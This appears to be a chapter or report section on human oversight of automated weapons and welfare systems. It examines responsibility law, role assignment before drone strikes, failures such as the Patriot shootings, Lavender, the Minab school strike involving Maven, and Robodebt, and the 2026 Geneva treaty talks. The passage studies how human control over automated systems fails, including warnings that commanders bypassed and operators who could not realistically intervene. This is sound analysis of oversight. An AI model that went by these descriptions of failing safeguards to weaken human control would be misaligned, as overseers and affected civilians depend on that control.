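*Don't blame me* examined how responsible overseers feel. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into difficulty, for example because of bad weather. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale,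 how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

Participants with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The single-action group also made better decisions in the first nine rounds, as expected, because the remaining action was always the right one. Reducing six actions to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but those with one action did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups, but ratings of the system's responsibility differed between participants with one action and those with six.

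The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The last round suggests a more worrying interpretation, because people who had several useless actions to choose from felt more responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented. If operators react in the same way, a few ineffective buttons could be enough to make them accept blame that belongs to someone else. The evidence for this is limited, because participants with more options made more mistakes in earlier rounds and may have been thinking of those crashes too. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible, and the participants were volunteers with nothing at stake.

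### What the law can reach

Criminal courts can punish individuals, but prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if they meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who deliberately sends the drone to attack the bus meets that test, but one who accepts a 5% chance of a wrongful attack does not. Even a commander who orders twenty such missions, with a 63% chance of at least one wrongful attack, probably doesn't know in this sense that one will happen.

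The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard to attacks on civilians, accepting recklessness as enough. That could cover a commander who ignored an obvious danger, but not one who was merely careless. In the mission with a 33% risk, none of the three people involved (the engineer, the planner and the commander) intended to harm civilians, and perhaps none of them knew the combined figure. A war crimes prosecutor would have little chance of convicting any of them. National military law can cover more conduct. In the United States, a court-martial can convict a soldier of dereliction of duty for neglect alone.

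*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of criminal-law doctrines that might help assign responsibility. Many legal systems treat a person who uses an innocent child to deliver poison as the poisoner, and a court could treat a drone as a similar instrument. But the person who used the drone would be guilty only if they had a criminal state of mind.

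Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. A prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over the perpetrators, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and did not take necessary and reasonable measures. For military commanders, the Rome Statute replaces "had reason to know" with "should have known". The doctrine covers a colonel who ignores reports that a captain is using a drone to murder prisoners. It is harder to apply when the drone itself selects the target, because a machine has no criminal intent and there may be no underlying crime for the colonel to have prevented. If reports from earlier missions show that the drone attacks ambulances, a direct charge against the officer who launches it again may be easier to prove.

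A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody identifies a guilty soldier. Under Additional Protocol I, it may have to pay compensation when those forces break the law of war. But a mistaken attack may be lawful if the forces took all feasible precautions, and then any payment is voluntary. Victims also find it hard to sue, because states generally have immunity in foreign courts for the acts of their armed forces. The elements that the experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 include measures on responsibility. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) responded to an earlier draft by arguing that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control.

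Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of intent, and often without proof of carelessness. The EU's 2024 directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It covers death, injury and damage to property, so Marta, the claimant in the earlier example, could not use it to recover lost benefits. In the United States, arms makers have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. Injured people may then have no claim against either the company or, in wartime, the government.

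Public law offers more for decisions like Marta's. A court or tribunal can cancel her debt, restore her payments or order the agency to decide again, without finding that any official meant to harm her. The court in The Hague that struck down the rules behind SyRI did not need to find a caseworker at fault. These remedies correct the decision, but they may not establish who approved a program that couldn't recognise care-home payments, or prevent the agency from buying another like it.

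### Assigning roles before a strike

Because the law often cannot hold individuals responsible afterwards, an army or agency should decide beforehand who is responsible for what. This requires more than the tracing condition, which a single well-informed person can satisfy.

1. List five decisions: approving the purpose, setting the limits, activating the system, monitoring it and investigating what it did.
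2. Put a named person and a deputy against each. "The chain of command" is not a name. The investigator must not hold any of the other roles.
3. Ask each person what the system will do in a difficult case, to test their knowledge.
4. Have each person use their power in a rehearsal, by refusing, delaying or stopping something.
5. If someone fails, change the system or the role, or don't go ahead.
6. Repeat the checks whenever the software, the mission or the staff change.

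Suppose that an army wants to send its drone to destroy a truck carrying rockets. The names are invented.

| Decision | Who answers for it | What they must know | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Colonel Ruiz | Why destroying the truck justifies the risk to civilians | Cancel the mission if the reason disappears |
| **Limits** | Major Okafor | The current false-match rate, the traffic and the combined risk | Shrink the area, shorten the flight or block a software update |
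| **Activation** | Captain Lind | What the drone cannot recognise, and what has changed today | Refuse or delay the launch |
| **Monitoring** | Sergeant Bauer | What is near the truck, and which command stops the attack | Abort in time |
| **Investigation** | Major Haddad, from outside the chain of command | How to read the drone's records | Seize the records and question everyone involved, including the manufacturer |

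The checks reveal two problems. Okafor gives the false-match rate as 0.5%, unaware that last week's update raised it to 1%. When testers park a bus beside the truck in the rehearsal, Bauer gets an alert four seconds before impact but needs six to abort the attack. Bauer would have been a moral crumple zone, with formal authority to stop the drone but no real chance of doing so.

Okafor therefore restores the old software and requires the drone to wait at a distance until Bauer confirms that the truck is alone. If the radio link fails, the drone must break off. Testers repeat the rehearsal, and Bauer now has thirty seconds. Lind may launch the drone only after that.

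If the drone still hits a bus, Haddad can compare what happened with what each person agreed to do. Bauer has to answer if the screen clearly showed the bus and Bauer confirmed the attack anyway. If the link failed and the drone continued because nobody had tested the rule for breaking off the attack, Okafor has to explain why. The manufacturer has to answer if the drone failed to follow a rule that had worked in every test. Several of them may be fully answerable at once. If Ruiz knew that the truck no longer carried rockets and let the mission continue, Bauer's mistake doesn't excuse Ruiz.

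Haddad may also find that everyone did their job properly and that the bus came out of a side road too late for anyone to react. In that case, nobody would deserve punishment, but Ruiz would still owe the parents an explanation of why the army took the risk. The state should compensate them even if the law doesn't require it. Okafor should not approve another flight near that road until the limits account for buses that appear that late.

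## How human control has failed in war and public administration

After a failure, an investigator needs to find out what the machine decided, what people knew, how long they had to act, whether they could reject that decision, and who was held responsible. Secrecy often prevents complete answers, but several cases are documented well enough to show where human control failed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

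On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile. A British military inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad and based on weapons from around the world instead of the threat in Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power.

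The crew had about a minute to decide, and they could have held their fire. But they believed the missile was coming at them, and they had little information to check the classification against. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew's training had focused on typical threats rather than false alarms.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but never ordered anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to start the attack.

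The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that operators had been "trained to trust the system's software". It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. During the war, the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. The British inquiry attributed the loss of the Tornado to a combination of faults, and nobody was prosecuted. Because the crew had so little time, the best chance to save the Tornado was to narrow the software's criteria before the war.

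### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham on an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved its wide use after checking the results for a sample of several hundred people and finding about 90% correct.

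One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, and reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths caused by errors, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and many of the people killed were not on it. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a limit that people set and that a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed.

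The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers said they were not required to find out why the machine had chosen someone. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required an independent examination but officers under pressure skipped it. Only the army's records could settle this, and it has not published them.

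### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. Teachers had heard that the war had begun and were sending the pupils home.

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show new, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. US records still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Just Security notes that a preliminary US inquiry attributed the strike to this outdated classification.

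Reports differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the analysts who compiled target lists over many years. On this account, software that compared old and new images, or simply searched the internet, might have prevented the strike.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's own review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis, which Torpey (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. They said the outdated record was entered with other candidates into the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps to plan attacks. Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory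 records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

A third account assigns more responsibility to senior commanders. Three sources told CNN that commanders had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were part of the platform the military used to develop targets. Ignoring a computer's warnings is different from trusting the computer too much, but the accounts are compatible, because junior staff may have relied on Maven to find bad data while their superiors dismissed the warnings they received.

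The role of Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, is also disputed. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents, and that such models were far from able to make targeting decisions. None of these reports shows that Claude chose the school.

Commanders had the authority to refuse the target and could have ordered an optional check of the intelligence behind it, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone ordered the check. Time was short because Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes and the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The rush came from the decision to strike so many places at once, not from the school suddenly appearing as a target. The school's record had been wrong for about ten years.

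A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the base. It found that the US had acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also found the US had relied on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

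An officer from outside the responsible command submitted a report in April, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that by early July nobody had ordered a further intelligence review that almost always follows such a strike. One US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace this review, and that the delay was due to failures going back years. Meanwhile, Central Command restricted access to the interviews with those involved, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

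### Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres of an attack. Some drones therefore carry software that takes over at this point. The pilot locks onto a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows the image until it hits, even if the link fails. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, puts the success rate at 70–80% with autonomous guidance and 10–20% without it.

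In this arrangement a person still chooses the target, but after the link fails the pilot cannot call off the attack if a soldier climbs out to surrender or the software switches to a passing car. The pilot usually lacks control for only seconds, which makes this far less dangerous than a nine-hour search by a Harpy NG.

There is less evidence about attacks by drones that choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out such attacks on a small scale. A Ukrainian developer quoted by Air Force Times said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. With both kinds of drone, human control can end before the attack does, but no independent body has published figures on how often either kind hits the wrong person, so it is unclear how much harm this has caused.

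### Three welfare scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but if someone did not supply their old payslips, the program divided the year's income by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, so the program would calculate her benefits as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen when she earned nothing. It would show an overpayment even though she had reported everything correctly.

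Before Robodebt, officials treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, often by asking the employer for pay records. Robodebt dropped most of this work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes years later. It sent about 20,000 letters a week, whereas officials had handled about 20,000 cases a year.

Michigan's MiDAS system went further and accused people of fraud, not just of owing money. From October 2013 to the summer of 2015, it compared unemployment claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two conflicted. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. Someone who did not answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of four times the disputed sum, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

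The state later reviewed MiDAS's fraud findings. It found that 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had decided alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 cases in which a person had taken some part. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Either way, human involvement that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is not an adequate safeguard.

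In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software played a smaller part. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose applications for officials to check by hand, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had a high score. But the harshest decisions came from people and their reading of the law, so some families would have faced them even if the risk model had been fair. The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and the highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019.

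| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People affected** | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| **Error rate** | No single figure, but averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt | 85% for the computer alone, 44% with some human involvement | No reliable figure for the risk model |
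| **How it surfaced** | Complaints, press reports and court cases | Lawsuits, legal-aid lawyers and a state review | A lawyer for the parents, journalists and two members of parliament |
| **Redress** | Refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation, with a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | Cancelled debts and at least €30,000 for each recognised parent |

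The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, and many parents waited years for a full assessment of their losses. An Australian royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for possible further action. Michigan argued for years that the people it had accused of unemployment fraud could not sue it for damages, until the state's supreme court ruled against it in 2022. In all three cases the public bore most of the financial cost, and few of the officials who had approved the systems were personally penalized.

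### Where control broke down

In several of these cases, a person approved the result but had nothing to compare it with. The Patriot crew saw a classification, the Dutch official saw an application marked as high risk, and the officer using Lavender saw a name and perhaps heard a man's voice. All three were in the loop, but they could not have detected the typical error because they did not have the fact that would have revealed it.

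Organisations also tended to cut their capacity to review decisions while the software increased the number of them. An agency that buys software to save on staff may lose the people who would have caught the software's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the time it introduced MiDAS. Torpey reports that the US military's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams examined the Minab site before the launch.

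More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so a single flaw can have wide effects. A wrong assumption about who checks for old data can affect every target file in the system, not just the one that a careless analyst might spoil. Fixes can spread as widely. After Minab, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and Torpey reports that they have already caught some anomalies.

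In these cases, someone often maintained the data, but nobody was responsible for checking that it suited the decision. Australia's tax records were accurate for calculating annual tax, and became misleading only when another agency used them to work out fortnightly income. At Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency ran the target database, Palantir ran the software, and Central Command chose the targets. Each could expect one of the others to notice that the record was out of date. A simple rule would give every record an expiry date and a named owner, and have the software block the use of expired records. Commanders could still override the block in an emergency, but they would have to sign for each target instead of bypassing warnings in bulk.

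Someone had often found the problem in time. The analyst's note about Minab is one example. In Australia, government lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings for the individuals concerned, did not appeal, and continued the scheme for everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other claimants could not use them. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The memo became public only in 2020.

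These objections failed because none of them automatically stopped anything. An agency could require that a legal warning or a successful appeal pause similar cases until a named official answers it in writing. That would cause some needless delays, but waiting does little harm in debt cases, and usually does little harm with targets prepared years in advance.

### What one success can show

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that used satellites to watch for a US nuclear attack. The computer reported one missile launch, then four more. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

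Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. He could act on these doubts because his job was to judge whether the warning was genuine. He later said that he had not been certain, and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly. The Patriot crew had less information and believed that they were about to be hit themselves.

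Petrov's case, which people often cite as proof that a human must stay in the loop, shows that a person can stop a machine's error when the stakes are as high as they can be. It doesn't show how often people do so. By the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Even that lower limit is too high, because Petrov is famous for having succeeded, so his case is not a fair sample. He was also not the last safeguard, since he did not control any missiles and others might have doubted the warning if he had passed it on.

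### The missing comparisons

The failures are not a fair sample either. Journalists investigate a system when it harms many people, and a fraud-detection program that works properly rarely makes the news, so eight or nine notorious cases are weak evidence of what share of such systems fail. Failures in war may instead be undercounted, because the victims' families may never learn that software was involved and the army can classify the evidence. Most of what is known about Lavender and Maven's role at Minab comes from unnamed sources, who may want to protect themselves or their unit.

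It is especially hard to know what people would have done without the machine. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed it was a military aircraft diving towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA picked the wrong building and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had questioned the target beforehand, but the attack went ahead. The errors that led to the bombing happened without any AI, which is a reason for caution about blaming AI for Minab.

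Figures that do compare people with machines can be a poor guide to a particular case. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These results may not apply to the 2026 version, and they measure object recognition in images, whereas the main known error at Minab was in a database.

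Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. An army could test whether Maven makes its targeting safer by giving the same old target files to teams with and without it, including some sites that had since become schools or clinics, and counting how many of those sites each team caught. A welfare agency could run a similar test on a random sample of claims. Such trials would cost little compared with the compensation Australia and the Netherlands have paid.

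## Who should set the limits

An army or a welfare agency need not test whether its software improves decisions unless someone with authority over it insists. The same goes for a drone's search area or the error threshold for detaining a defendant. Several bodies could set such limits:

| | Source of authority | What it knows best | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commanders and officials** | Law, and orders from a government | Today's mission or caseload | The people they attack or investigate |
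| **Companies** | Their right to choose what they sell | How the software fails | Almost everyone except customers and investors |
| **Courts** | Constitutions and human rights law | The case in front of them | People who never sue |
| **Legislatures** | Elections | What voters will accept | Foreigners and outvoted minorities |
| **States acting by treaty** | The consent of governments | What rival states will accept | People whose government ignores them or has not joined |
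| **Polls and citizens' assemblies** | People speaking for themselves | What matters to those they ask | Anyone they do not ask |

Some limits are better set by one body than another. For example, only the commander of a drone mission can know that a market opens under the drone's route at nine o'clock. But the commander also wants the mission to succeed, and is therefore a poor judge of how much danger to the shoppers is acceptable.

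### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty can bind rival armies at the same time, which no national law can do. The UN weapons convention has five protocols, each regulating one type of weapon, such as blinding lasers. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a sixth, on autonomous weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the plan allowed 25 days of talks and required a draft in 2027. It would have built on the elements government experts had agreed in September.

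Most states wanted negotiations, though the size of the majority depends on the question. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to urge the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that nine abstained and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. An "instrument" need not be binding, however, so a vote in favour was not necessarily a vote for a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument, but only 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published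 halfway through the November conference, counts 98, which Jurist describes as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

The conference began on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks, on optional guidelines.

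*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then became weaker. The account comes from a newsletter by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what that was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other two words had been removed.

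States gave government experts a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows with limits, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might see the glass as half empty, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Supporters of a treaty gained a deadline, and the word "instrument" does not exclude a treaty, but any of the 128 parties can still block one in 2028.

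### The case against a treaty now

According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

Russia had set out its reasons in September, in a meeting that the United Nations transcribed. It said that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions as a precaution. It also expected autonomous weapons to have large advantages that could reduce harm in war. The United States preferred voluntary norms, which governments can revise more quickly than a treaty if the technology changes. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that inspectors can't easily check the software in a rival's drones, so a treaty might restrain only the states that keep their word.

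The concern about cheating is serious, though voluntary guidelines would be just as hard to verify. The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing, because governments disagree about what it requires. In September, Canada and the ICRC could not agree on whether every autonomous weapon needs all the listed limits. Austria warned the same month that a lack of legal clarity would lead to a "myriad of national approaches".

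Requiring consensus helps keep in the talks states that might leave if they could be outvoted, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve much more if it included the armies that are building them. But it also lets the state with the most to lose from a limit prevent everyone from adopting it. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil and other supporters of binding rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving Geneva with nothing.

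### Ways around the veto

The convention itself offers one possible route. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the majority at 65. Of the 76 states willing to negotiate on the experts' text, 70 are parties to the convention, which is enough on paper. But those states had endorsed the text before the cuts of early September, and had not promised to confront Russia and the United States. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same way as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could claim a veto there too.

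The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote, but it cannot make the states that matter most accept it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted the same text days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. It also launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

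Willing states can also negotiate on their own. In 1996 the parties to the UN weapons convention restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. The process that led to a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, resembles the events of 2026 even more closely. In November 2006 a review conference of the same convention failed to agree to start negotiations. Norway began a separate process three months later, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

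The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the bans still affected some companies and armies in non-member countries. Textron, the last US manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, saying the political climate had made it hard to get sales approved. War and the threat of it have weakened the bans. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban because of the threat from Russia.

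Autonomous weapons are a harder case than either. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but a software update may turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one. Many armies also considered mines dispensable, while Ukraine and Russia badly want drones that still work when the enemy jams their radio links. A treaty among willing states would be most useful for rules that the consensus talks have left out, especially a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for such a ban in November. The treaty would bind only its members at first, but it could make the weapons harder to export and more embarrassing to use.

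### What rivals have agreed about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, which also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision. Including those actions matters because a president could act on a false warning from a computer, just as the Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification.

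These are political statements, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking them, and Russia joined neither. They were also relatively easy to make, since no leader wants to give up the power to decide on nuclear war. An army that promises to keep a person involved in every drone attack gives up an advantage. The nuclear commitments show that rivals can agree on a principle of human control, but they are weak evidence that the same rivals will accept limits on weapons they expect to use every day.

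### A company's limits on its customer

In early 2026, the US defence department and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, fell out over who decides how the military may use an AI model. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work, on terms that excluded mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. It said it did not want to do either of these things, but that a supplier could not dictate its operational decisions.

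Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which allowed all lawful uses and, according to OpenAI, still protected similar limits.

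Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. These interim rulings concerned the government's powers and did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

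A company has some good reasons to set such limits. Its engineers may know better than military commanders how often the model misidentifies what is in a picture or produces false information. A seller may normally refuse to supply a product for a use it considers wrong, and the customer can go elsewhere. Legislatures are also slow, and if no law requires human control over an attack, a contract clause may be the only outside restriction.

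The main objection is that nobody elected the company. If an elected government may lawfully do something, a handful of executives should not be able to stop it, particularly during a war, when the army may have no time to replace the software. Executives also answer to investors and can change their minds. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A customer that dislikes one company's terms can also turn to a competitor, as the department did.

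This objection is strongest against a supplier that tries to supervise individual missions or switches off a system the army already depends on, and much weaker against one that states its terms before the sale. A government can refuse those terms and buy from someone else, but punishing the company for offering them deters other experts from saying that a system isn't ready.

Anthropic's two limits also left a great deal out. The limit on surveillance protected only people in the United States, and the limit on weapons did not cover decision-support systems such as Maven. The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order. Whatever part Claude played in it, full compliance with the company's terms would not have required anyone to check the record of the school in Minab.

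### What surveys measure

Ipsos carried out the best-known international survey on autonomous weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020 and published it in 2021. Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and explained that these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones whose targets people choose. Of those who answered, 61% were opposed, 21% in favour and the rest unsure. In India, however, a majority was in favour. Among opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable.

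A newer poll found even stronger support for regulation. In October 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published a Dynata survey in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Løvold reports similar results from France and Germany. But "control" is broad enough that someone who wants a total ban and someone who wants only better testing could both say yes, so the survey does not show how many people would support any particular treaty.

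Experiments show that public support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on the situation. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave Americans different scenarios. They became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect US troops. Horowitz was testing campaigners' argument that public opposition counts against the weapons because the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience". That argument is harder to make if opposition shrinks when people imagine their own soldiers in danger.

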